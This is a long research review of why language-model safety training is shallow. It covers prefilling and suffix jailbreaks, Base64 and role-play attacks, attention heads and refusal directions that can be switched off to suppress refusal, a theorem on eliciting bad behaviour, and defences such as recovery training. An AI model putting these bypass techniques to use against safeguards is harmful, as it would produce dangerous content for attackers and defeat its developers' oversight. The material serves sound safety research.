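Qi and colleagues tried to deepen Llama 2's alignment by training it on 256 "safety recovery examples", in which the reply to a harmful request starts as a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. The model learns to produce the refusal given the harmful beginning, which was empty half of the time and otherwise a random length between 1 and 100 tokens. To preserve the model's normal behaviour, the team mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

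| Attack on Llama 2-7B chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens fixed | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 tokens fixed | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions in the response, as intended.

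The training helped least against GCG, which adds an optimised suffix to the prompt. A prefilled opening acts only through the words already in the reply, but a suffix stays in the prompt and may go on influencing every later token. The suffix may therefore do more than produce a compliant opening.

### Why the training signal gathers at the start

Qi and colleagues thought that ordinary training lacks examples of a model recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example replies for training do not start a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening it could learn to recover from.

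*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause in the training process. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the parameter would change the loss. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters that shape it receive gradient contributions from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes only to its own term, and its signal weakens as it passes through a longer context. Safety training therefore changes the early positions thoroughly but the later ones only partly, which Bach and colleagues call incomplete learning.

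They looked for traces of it by counting "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives more probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onward, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts alone are weak evidence, because any two models that differ will each give some tokens more probability than the other does. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some differences may be unrelated to safety.

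In a further experiment, Bach and colleagues adjusted the token scores of Llama 3.1-8B's chat version as it wrote. They lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the gap between the two. With the first four tokens of the reply fixed, attack success fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This procedure only amplifies existing differences, so it would have had no effect if the two models had matched exactly after the opening. Safety training had therefore changed the chat model's predictions beyond the opening, but too weakly to change the reply without amplification.

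Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derived a more exact result for training that minimises the expected harm of a model's own replies. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Position t then contributes to the gradient

E[ Cov( h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | y_<t) ) ]

where the covariance runs over possible next tokens y_t and the expectation over the text before them. The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction in which training would have to move the parameters to make a token more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training has no reason to prefer any of them. If the first k tokens settle whether a reply is harmful, all positions after k contribute nothing.

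Young also bounds the contribution when harm is not fully settled. The bound depends on "harm information", the average variance in h_t that the choice of token t produces. In the invented example, the base model's harm information is about 100 times as high at the first token as at the second. In the shallow model, which refuses 99% of the time, the ratio is about 1,000. The signal for learning to turn back fades as the model gets better at refusing from the start, as Qi and colleagues had described informally.

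Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. This is strictly true only if a response's harmfulness is settled early. Real models occasionally turn back, so later words still provide a weak training signal. Young proposes adding a penalty when the model, given a harmful opening, assigns too little probability to refusal words. After the point where harm is settled, a penalty of strength β adds β to the log-odds of a refusal word. With β = 3, a 0.1% chance of breaking off becomes 2%, which is the difference between the two models in the example. Training on recovery examples has much the same effect, and Young's result explains why it works. The guarantee covers only the kinds of openings included in training.

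*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shallowness of safety training to next-token prediction. Its theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and assumes that a few tokens into a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient at such positions shrinks in proportion to √ε, because the model has almost nothing left to learn there. Training therefore changes the first few tokens, and the base model completes the refusal by continuing what it has started. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in Llama 2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off around 0.5, which is too low for the theorem's bound to restrict the gradient. The measurements support the general tendency, as Lyu and colleagues say, but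 not the theorem's strict assumption.

The training data may add to the effect. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate team (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that preferred replies often differ from rejected ones mainly in their early tokens. These explanations are compatible, and they all imply that more training of the usual kind will make a model's first words more reliable without much improving the rest of the response.

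### Openings of hundreds of tokens

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested how far into a response the protection from recovery training extends. They had models continue from openings of up to thousands of tokens, taken from long harmful answers that a deliberately misaligned model had written, and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. A model that drifted into harmless text or refused after those 50 tokens counted as not refusing.

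On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, an opening of 25 fixed tokens was enough to cut the refusal rates of ordinary open models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 withstood longer openings but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Training a model to refuse in mid-reply helped. After 500 fixed tokens, the ordinary Gemma 2-9B chat model refused in 0% to 1.3% of cases across four sets of requests, while a version with this training refused in 47.0% to 61.3%. The extra training still had a large effect at that depth, but it failed in about half of the cases. Zhang and colleagues say the likely result is an arms race between the depth of alignment and the length of the opening.

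The models began refusing again when made to reassess what they had written. One method interrupts the reply at intervals and inserts the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Training has taught the model to decide at that point whether to refuse, and it now does so with its own harmful text in its context. If the next few tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the reply. Otherwise it discards the interruption and continues. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even when 500 tokens of its reply had been fixed in advance. Asking Gemma whether its previous response was harmful also worked in 95.0% to 99.2% of cases, though it raised wrongful refusals on a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 14.0% to 20.6%.

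A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations at the inserted tokens did even better, detecting harmful replies in nearly all cases at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. This included replies from DeepSeek models that seldom refused when interrupted. The information that a reply is harmful is therefore still present deep into the reply, but the model does not act on it during ordinary generation.

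### Training methods that spread refusal further

Several newer methods try to build this recovery into the model. Bach and colleagues extended their penalty on base-favoured tokens into a training method and tested it with longer fixed openings. Attack success fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama 2-7B it fell from 23.0% to 0.5%, only slightly below the 0.8% reached with recovery examples in the same test.

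Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of training instead of the examples. DPO normally takes its preference pairs in random order and compares the model with the same frozen copy throughout. Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs from easy to hard, trained in three stages and updated the frozen copy after each stage. They started from models whose safeguards others had removed, and they measured how much less likely each token of a harmful reply became:

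δ(t) = log π_before(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_after(y_t | x, y_<t)

Between positions 20 and 100, ordinary DPO averaged 3.3 and the staged method averaged 9.0. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama 3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B, and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B.

The figure of 3.3 for ordinary DPO is surprisingly high. With natural logarithms, it means that a harmful token well after the opening has become about 27 times less likely. Prefilling still succeeded in a third to more than half of cases. Making one harmful wording unlikely does not make a model refuse, because it can continue the harmful answer in other words. Measures of depth based on a fixed text, including the KL curve, can miss this.

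Lyu and colleagues question whether depth is the right goal. In their main test, the reply starts as a refusal, but a short harmful passage appears partway through. A model that had merely learned to start well, or to keep refusing for longer, should cope with this, but the chat version of Llama 2-7B mostly followed the harmful passage. They then trained the model further in three ways, using 50-token passages where the method called for harmful text. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for shorter and longer passages.

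| Further training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Refusals after a harmful passage at varying positions | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

For the last method, the training program tried 32 positions for each passage and used the one where the model was most likely to continue the passage. Training the model to recover from harmful openings only partly carried over to harmful passages in the middle of a response. Training on varied positions protected the model in both situations, but both methods worked less well against openings of 100 tokens than against openings of 25. The model had learned to recover from situations resembling its training examples,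 so the number of protected tokens is only a rough measure of what it learned.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that the first tokens decide the reply and try to make better use of them. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then its answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. On five sets of such attacks, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. However, refusals of harmless requests on one test also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. When Ma and colleagues overwrote the model's decision, its answers became safer or less safe accordingly. The method thus gives the model a better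 basis for its decision, but an attacker with control over the reply could still try to overwrite that decision.

### Who can still fix the opening

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its replies. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 such models from six developers with 23 kinds of opening and found all of them vulnerable. On six large recent models, the best single kind of opening, tried in up to five versions per request, succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for most of the others. When success with any of the 23 kinds counted, the rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models.

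These figures allow the attacker many attempts, but the team also sent each plain request the same number of times. Most models resisted the plain requests fairly well, and the main exception was DeepSeek-R1, with a success rate of 83%. An attack counted as successful only if two judges both rated the reply as substantially helpful to the attacker, so merely agreeing to help was not enough. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. Some reasoning models were more resistant. For the thinking version of Qwen3-Next, the success rate was 75% even when success with any opening counted. Openings tailored to a particular reasoning model raised the rate again.

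On commercial services, the provider decides whether users may prefill. Anthropic once recommended prefilling to developers in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, but has since withdrawn it. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for the software framework Agno, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it on any of these services. In the user forum post *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reported the same restriction for Claude Opus 4.7 on Databricks. The change removes the easiest way to exploit shallow alignment in Claude, but it does not alter how the model would continue if another attack led it to write an agreeing opening itself.

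### What depth implies for transfer

If shallow alignment explains why jailbreaks transfer, an attack that only secures the opening should work on every shallowly aligned model and fail on a deeply aligned one. The chance of success on a target is a product:

P(success) = P(the attack secures the opening) × P(the target completes the answer after that opening)

Depth mainly affects the second factor. Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 on any model that allows it, so the same openings should work on almost all such models. Struppek and colleagues found this with openings they had prepared without regard to the target model.

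Shallow alignment makes a model easier to exploit once its opening words change, but a suffix found on another model still has to change them. Llama 2-7B was shallowly aligned, and fixing its first five output tokens was enough to produce a harmful reply in 42.1% of the cases that Qi and colleagues tested. Yet Meade and colleagues could not break it with suffixes found on other models, most likely because the suffixes failed to change its first words.

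The prediction for deeply aligned models has some support. Zhang and colleagues applied the same 500-token openings to the ordinary and the deepened Gemma 2-9B, and only the deepened model often refused. This comes close to varying depth alone, but the openings were fixed, so the test doesn't cover attacks that must first get the model to produce one. Kumar and colleagues tested suffixes transferred from versions of the models with their original safeguards. Compared with ordinary DPO, staged training lowered the success rate from 23.6% to 10.4% on Llama 3-8B, from 31.6% to 13.4% on Qwen3-8B and from 16.4% to 2.7% on Yi-1.5-9B. But it also cut harmful replies to plain requests from 23.5% to 9.9% on average, so the suffixes may have failed more often because the models were more likely to refuse at the first token, not because they recovered later.

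Neither experiment measures how well a complete jailbreak transfers when only the depth of safety training varies. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model that refuse equally often at the first token, with and without the attack, but differ in how readily they return to refusing after they start to comply. They would then try suffixes found on a third model on both copies. In the invented example, a suffix that halves the refusal rate at the first token would succeed 45% of the time on the shallow copy and 7% on the deep one.

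## Continuing a harmful text and refusing it as competing processes inside a model

Fixing the start of a reply makes a harmful continuation likely, but safety training sometimes prevents it, as it often did in Llama 2-7B even after 40 fixed tokens. Several research teams therefore treat a jailbreak as the outcome of two competing processes, continuing the text and refusing it, and have looked for the parts of the model behind each. If continuation comes from pretraining and refusal from each developer's safety training, transfer should depend on which process an attack exploits.

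### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training and built attacks from each. They called one failure competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. For example, the prompt can tell the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking opening. Training to follow instructions favours writing that opening, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. The effect resembles prefilling, but here the model has to write the opening itself.

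Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. When told to begin its reply with a chosen opening, GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the opening was only a greeting. Rules against common words of refusal succeeded on 25%, and inverted rules that encouraged those words succeeded on 0%. These controls leave the form of the prompt almost unchanged, so they are good evidence that the content of the instruction matters. The numbers are small, though, since 22% is seven requests and 6% is two. The chosen opening never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

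The other failure, mismatched generalisation, occurs because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 34% of them and Claude v1.3 to 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer, apparently because it could not decode the request. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to this attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was more capable, even though it was also more strongly aligned. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 complied with disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

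Combinations of jailbreak techniques worked best, and one succeeded on 93% of 317 further requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise combines techniques that a model resists separately, so that requests fall outside what its safety training covers.

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem. The RLHF objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, includes terms that keep the model close to its base model and preserve its ability to predict pretraining text. Training has to balance these terms against safety at any model size. More capable models can also interpret more kinds of disguised request, which safety training then has to cover. The trade-off in the objective means that safety requires some sacrifice, but not necessarily a large one. Recovery training, for example,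 made Llama 2 far more resistant to prefilling with little loss of usefulness.

### The same phrase before and after the end marker

Wei and colleagues could study the conflict only through the models' behavior, because they had no access to the parameters of GPT-4 or Claude. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, examined two open models, the chat version of Llama 2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made two versions of each harmful request by adding the same short phrase of agreement in different positions. The control version had the phrase at the end of the user's message, while the jailbreak version had it just after the marker that closes the message, a simple form of prefilling.

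The attack never succeeded on Llama 2 when the phrase was inside the user's message, but when the phrase came after the marker, it succeeded on 16% of requests from AdvBench, 26% from JailbreakBench and 58% from MaliciousInstruct. Qwen2.5 complied with some requests even when the phrase was inside the user's message, but moving it after the marker raised the compliance rate by more than 30 percentage points on several sets, to as much as 68%. The words were identical in both versions, so their position must account for the difference.

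### How to find and test an attention head

Both models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. Each layer contains attention heads, each of which gathers information from the tokens so far, giving some more weight than others, and adds the result to the current token's vector. Llama 2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. The rest of each layer works on one token at a time, so only heads can carry information from a harmful word to the place where the reply begins.

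Because the heads add their outputs, a researcher can change one and leave the others in that layer alone:

new vector = old vector + w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w_H o_H

Here o₁ to o_H are the outputs of a layer's H heads, and each w is normally 1. Setting a head's w to 0 removes its contribution, and setting w to 5 makes the contribution five times as large. Later layers take the changed vector as input, so the effect of changing several heads together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

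Deng and colleagues first used path patching to narrow down the candidate heads. This method runs the model on both versions of a prompt, copies one head's output from one run into the other, and measures how the next-token probabilities change. In Llama 2, a few heads had strong effects, notably in layers 15–17 and 25–27. The team then switched off each of the ten most influential heads while the phrase stood after the marker. They called a head a safety head if switching it off raised the attack's success rate, and a continuation head if doing so lowered the rate.

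The table gives attack success rates on Llama 2-7B in per cent, with the phrase after the marker.

| Change to three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 24.0 | 58.0 |
| Safety heads amplified five times | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Safety heads off | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Continuation heads amplified five times | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
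| Random heads off | 15.6 | 23.0 | 58.0 |

Amplifying three of Llama 2's 1,024 heads could cut the success rate on AdvBench to about a quarter or multiply it by four. One continuation head produced most of the rise, to 53.9%. In Qwen2.5, amplifying the two kinds of head also had opposite effects.

Switching heads off had a smaller effect than amplifying them. Without the three continuation heads, the AdvBench rate was still 70% of its original value. Without the three safety heads, the attack still failed on 66% of requests. Other components must also contribute to continuing and refusing. Amplifying a head shows that it can influence the outcome, but removing it better indicates how much the unmodified model relies on it. Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak arises mainly from the conflict between continuation and safety. The removal results show that these heads contribute to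 that conflict, but not that they account for most of it.

### Weaknesses in the causal evidence

The description of the patching step contains an apparent error. Deng and colleagues score each head by

Δ = KL(P_clean ‖ P_jailbreak) − KL(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

where the P terms are the model's next-token probabilities in three runs. The clean run uses the control prompt, which the model refuses. According to the written definition, the patched run is a clean run with one head's output copied from the jailbreak run. A head with no influence would then leave the refusal unchanged, make the last term zero and receive the highest possible score. Yet Deng and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the head restores refusal and lies on the path that enables the jailbreak.

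Deng and colleagues' interpretation fits the reverse procedure, which copies a head's output from the clean run into the jailbreak run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which they cite for the method, tests patching in that direction. The direction matters because copying from the clean run shows which activations are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying into it shows which ones can break the behaviour, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. They also report only minor changes for most heads, as one would expect from the reverse procedure, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the experiment. In any case, patching only selected the candidate heads, and the causal evidence comes from removing and amplifying them.

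That evidence also has limits. The team classified heads by their effect on success rates for the same three sets of requests that appear in the table, so the removal results are partly true by definition. The random heads serve as a control for removal, but the table has no matching control for amplification, and making any head five times as strong might disrupt a model. Deng and colleagues say they counted successes by rule-based matching, although their appendix also contains instructions for a language-model judge. If the rules checked only for refusals, garbled replies could have counted as successes and inflated the rates for amplified continuation heads. However, the published examples are coherent, and garbling would not explain why amplifying safety heads lowered the rate.

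The team also cut every reply at 32 tokens. That is enough to show whether a model starts to comply, but a reply that later turned into a refusal would still count as a success. Finally, both models have about 7 billion parameters, and neither is recent.

Other removal experiments have produced conflicting results. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that suppressing eight attention heads raised the success rate from 0% to over 95% on requests the model normally refused. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), by contrast, switching off up to 20 safety heads reversed at most one refusal in each of three models. The teams selected heads by different methods, so the "safety heads" in one experiment may have little in common with those in the other.

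### The refusal direction

Heads influence a reply through the vectors to which they add, and researchers have also looked for refusal in those vectors. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

The researchers calculated r at several layers and at several template tokens after the instruction, then kept the version that best controlled refusal. They tested 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the component along r from every activation largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones.

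The same work examined one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. A random suffix left the activation along r high, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of a harmless request. The eight heads that contributed most to r shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This suffix therefore weakened refusal directly, whereas Deng and colleagues' phrase started the reply for the model. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues studied seven kinds of jailbreak on five models and found that the attacks had both effects, strengthening components that favour agreement and suppressing those that favour refusal.

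Later work found more than one direction that can control refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of such directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although steering along any of them had similar effects on behaviour. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal without containing everything the model represents about it.

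It was also unclear whether the direction represented refusal or made a request seem harmful. After the 2024 team added it, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, citing the dangers of yoga.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished these possibilities by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token, just before the reply. The useful cases were harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but resembled those for other accepted instructions just before the reply. The model seemed to encode whether an instruction was harmful at the earlier position and whether to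 refuse it at the later one. Removing the template tokens in between also made models refuse harmful requests much less often.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a separate direction for harm. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. To test each direction, they asked models whether a request could cause harm. The correct answer is yes for a harmful request and no for a harmless one, which reverses the usual link between harm and refusal. Adding the harm direction to a harmless request changed the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction pushed the answer towards no, even for a harmful request. The harm direction changed the model's assessment, while the refusal direction mainly made refusal words more likely.

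Deng and colleagues ran a similar test on their safety heads. They asked the models whether each request was illegal or harmful and multiplied the heads' outputs by different factors. The table gives the percentage of harmful AdvBench requests that each model identified as harmful.

| Factor | Llama 2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 51.5 | 97.1 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
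| 5 | 96.2 | 44.6 |

Llama 2's safety heads apparently help it recognise harm. Switching them off greatly reduced recognition, and amplifying them raised the share of harmless requests labelled harmful only from 0.2% to 2.0%, so they did not simply make the model answer "yes". In Qwen2.5, switching the heads off did not affect recognition. Amplifying them made the model answer "no" more often, much as the refusal direction did in Zhao and colleagues' test. Deng and colleagues conclude that these heads carry out refusals. The result from switching the heads off is stronger evidence, because a large amplification might also have damaged the model's ability to answer.

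The two functions can also coexist in one model. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) compared pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differed in a single word. They looked for heads that paid more attention to the harmful word, and for heads that contributed to refusal while the model wrote its reply. In six models, the detection heads were mostly in early and middle layers, and the refusal heads came later. Switching off the detection heads weakened the signal from the refusal heads. Deng and colleagues' search may therefore have found different stages of a similar process in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. If so, the difference between their two sets of heads would be weak evidence that the models refuse in fundamentally different ways.

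If a model recognizes harm and refuses requests through separate processes, a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still recognizes the harm. Zhao and colleagues found this for some jailbreaks. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its representation of harm. Yin and colleagues found that successful attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3 suppressed some early attention heads, while safety signals in the middle layers persisted. But other attacks also affect how the model recognizes harm. He and colleagues found that jailbreaks moved the model's representations of harmful requests towards those of safe ones, and *HARC* (2026) describes attacks that suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the reply begins.

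A signal of harm in a model's activations does not necessarily mean that the model understands the harm. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors based on such signals in 15 models. At the same false-alarm rate, the monitors detected harmful requests no better than the models' own refusals did. The paper also cites evidence that a harm direction calculated at the instruction may reflect particular words. A detection head that responds to a single harmful word could have the same limitation.

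### Strengthening the safety heads

Deng and colleagues also built a defence that amplifies both kinds of head by a factor of three and contrasts their effects. A coefficient, α, sets the strength of the steering. With α = 3, the attack success rates on Llama 2 were 11% on JailbreakBench and 10% on MaliciousInstruct, compared with 26% and 58% without the defence, though the team may have used a different judge for the undefended rates. With α = 2, the rates on Qwen2.5 were 9% and 7%.

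More steering did not always make the models safer. Raising α from 2 to 4 on Qwen2.5 increased the attack success rate to 18% on both sets, so α needs tuning for each model. Deng and colleagues assess the trade-off by averaging four scores: resistance on each of the two attack sets, general knowledge and instruction following. A ten-point gain in resistance on one set cancels a ten-point loss of general knowledge, so a model can score well overall despite a substantial loss of ability. They also trained a student model to imitate the steered one, which builds the behaviour into the student's parameters.

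Chu and colleagues measured the side effects of a related method more directly. They permanently strengthened the detection heads, the refusal heads and certain neurons that pass signals between them. Under GCG attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 43.2% to 69.7% on average across six models, while accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7%. *HARC* instead fine-tunes the model to couple the harm and refusal directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusing.

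### Shared continuation and different refusals

Competition between the two processes suggests why some attacks transfer better than others. Suppose that a model's probability of complying is

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^(R − C))

where R is the strength of refusal and C the strength of continuation. Let R − C be 2 in a weakly aligned model and 4 in a strongly aligned one. Without an attack, they comply 12% and 2% of the time. An attack that raises C by 3 in both models brings these rates to 73% and 27%. An attack that lowers R by 3 in the weak model also reaches 73% there. But if it does so by disrupting heads that have no counterpart in the strong model, the strong model's rate stays at 2%. Both attacks look equally good on the source, and only the one that acts on the shared process transfers.

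Models plausibly share the continuation process, because they all learn to continue text during pretraining. Moving the agreeing phrase raised the success rate on both Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, as would be expected if they shared this process. However, Deng and colleagues did not test whether an attack found on one model transferred to the other, and different mechanisms could produce similar behaviour. Their definition of a continuation head also does not require the head to help continue ordinary text.

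There is more direct evidence that refusal differs between models. Wei and colleagues tried a popular role-play prompt that succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% to GPT-4, but on none to Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. The 2024 work on the refusal direction also found that model families differ. After the direction was removed from the parameters, attacks on Llama 2-7B succeeded 79.9% of the time without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the model's default one. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 74.8% and 79.2%. Removing one direction was enough in Qwen, while Llama 2's system prompt still produced many refusals through some other mechanism.

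## Whether next-token prediction makes jailbreaks unavoidable

If models learn during pretraining to continue harmful text, safety training may make that behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) formalised this concern as a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved sources of text. If the two are different enough, some prompt will bring out the ill-behaved source, however small its share. The theorem is narrower than a proof that jailbreaks can't be fixed, which is how some readers have taken it, and it depends on assumptions that experiments only partly support.

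### A model as a mixture of two sources

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of author, some polite and some abusive. Wolf and colleagues sort them into two groups and write the probability that the model gives to a text as

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the probability of the text under the ill-behaved sources, and P₊ is its probability under the well-behaved ones. The weight α is the share of P₋ before the model has read any prompt, and it is very small in a well-aligned model.

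A prompt shifts these weights as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s,

log (weight of P₋ / weight of P₊) = log (α / (1 − α)) + log (P₋(s) / P₊(s))

The first term on the right gives the starting log-odds, which are strongly negative in an aligned model. The second is the evidence in the prompt, which is positive if an ill-behaved author would be more likely than a well-behaved one to write s.

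The theorem requires three assumptions. First, the weight α must be above zero. Second, the two sources must be distinguishable, meaning each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds, on average, more than some fixed amount β to the log-odds. Third, P₋ must stay ill-behaved after any prompt. Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the average score of the next sentence under P₋ must never rise above some negative number γ.

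Given these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

n = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof uses the fact that texts of n sentences drawn from P₋ carry more than nβ units of evidence on average, so at least one such text must carry more than nβ units. With that text as the prompt, the model's score differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 × ((1 − α)/α) × e^(−nβ). This bound falls below ε once n reaches the stated length.

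The result concerns an average score and does not show that the probability of harm reaches 1. Suppose every sentence scores either −1 or +1 and γ is −0.2. An ill-behaved source with that average writes bad sentences only 60% of the time, and the theorem guarantees no higher rate for the model as a whole. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can choose the entire prompt, whereas a real attacker wants an answer to a particular request.

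### Fourteen sentences or twenty-eight

Suppose each sentence of the prompt adds one unit to the log-odds (β = 1). The table gives the number of sentences P₋ needs to reach even odds and to reach 99% of the weight.

| Starting weight of P₋ | Even odds | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 7 | 12 |
| One in a million | 14 | 19 |
| One in a million million | 28 | 33 |

Training that makes the ill-behaved source a million times rarer only doubles the prompt length needed for even odds, from 14 sentences to 28. To protect a model that accepts 1,000 sentences of input, developers would have to reduce α below about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. These lengths are sufficient, but a shorter prompt may also work.

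If a provider samples n replies and delivers the best-behaved one, the guaranteed length grows by log n, or about 7 sentences for 1,000 replies. A system prompt of good behaviour increases the length more, because it supplies evidence for P₊. Wolf and colleagues estimate from a measurement on Llama 2-13B that each sentence of such a prompt adds about 1.5 sentences to the guaranteed length, plus a smaller term. The model's own refusals during a conversation increase the length in the same way.

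### Transfer between models that share the sources

An attack succeeds on a model, meaning it reaches even odds, when the evidence in the prompt exceeds log((1 − α)/α). If a weak and a strong model differ only in α, any prompt long enough for the strong model is also long enough for the weak one, but a prompt long enough for the weak model may be too short for the strong one. In the example, a 28-sentence prompt gives P₋ 59% of the weight in the strong model and almost all of it in the weak one. A 14-sentence prompt gives P₋ 55% in the weak model but about one part in 800,000 in the strong one.

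This asymmetry disappears if the same sentence carries different amounts of evidence in the two models. Wolf and colleagues found a hint of this when their estimate of β was about five times as high for the chat version of Llama 2-13B as for a model without alignment training. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with each sentence. If β were 5 in the strong model and 1 in the weak one, 6 sentences would bring out bad behaviour in the strong model, but P₋ would still have a weight of only about 1 in 2,500 in the weak one.

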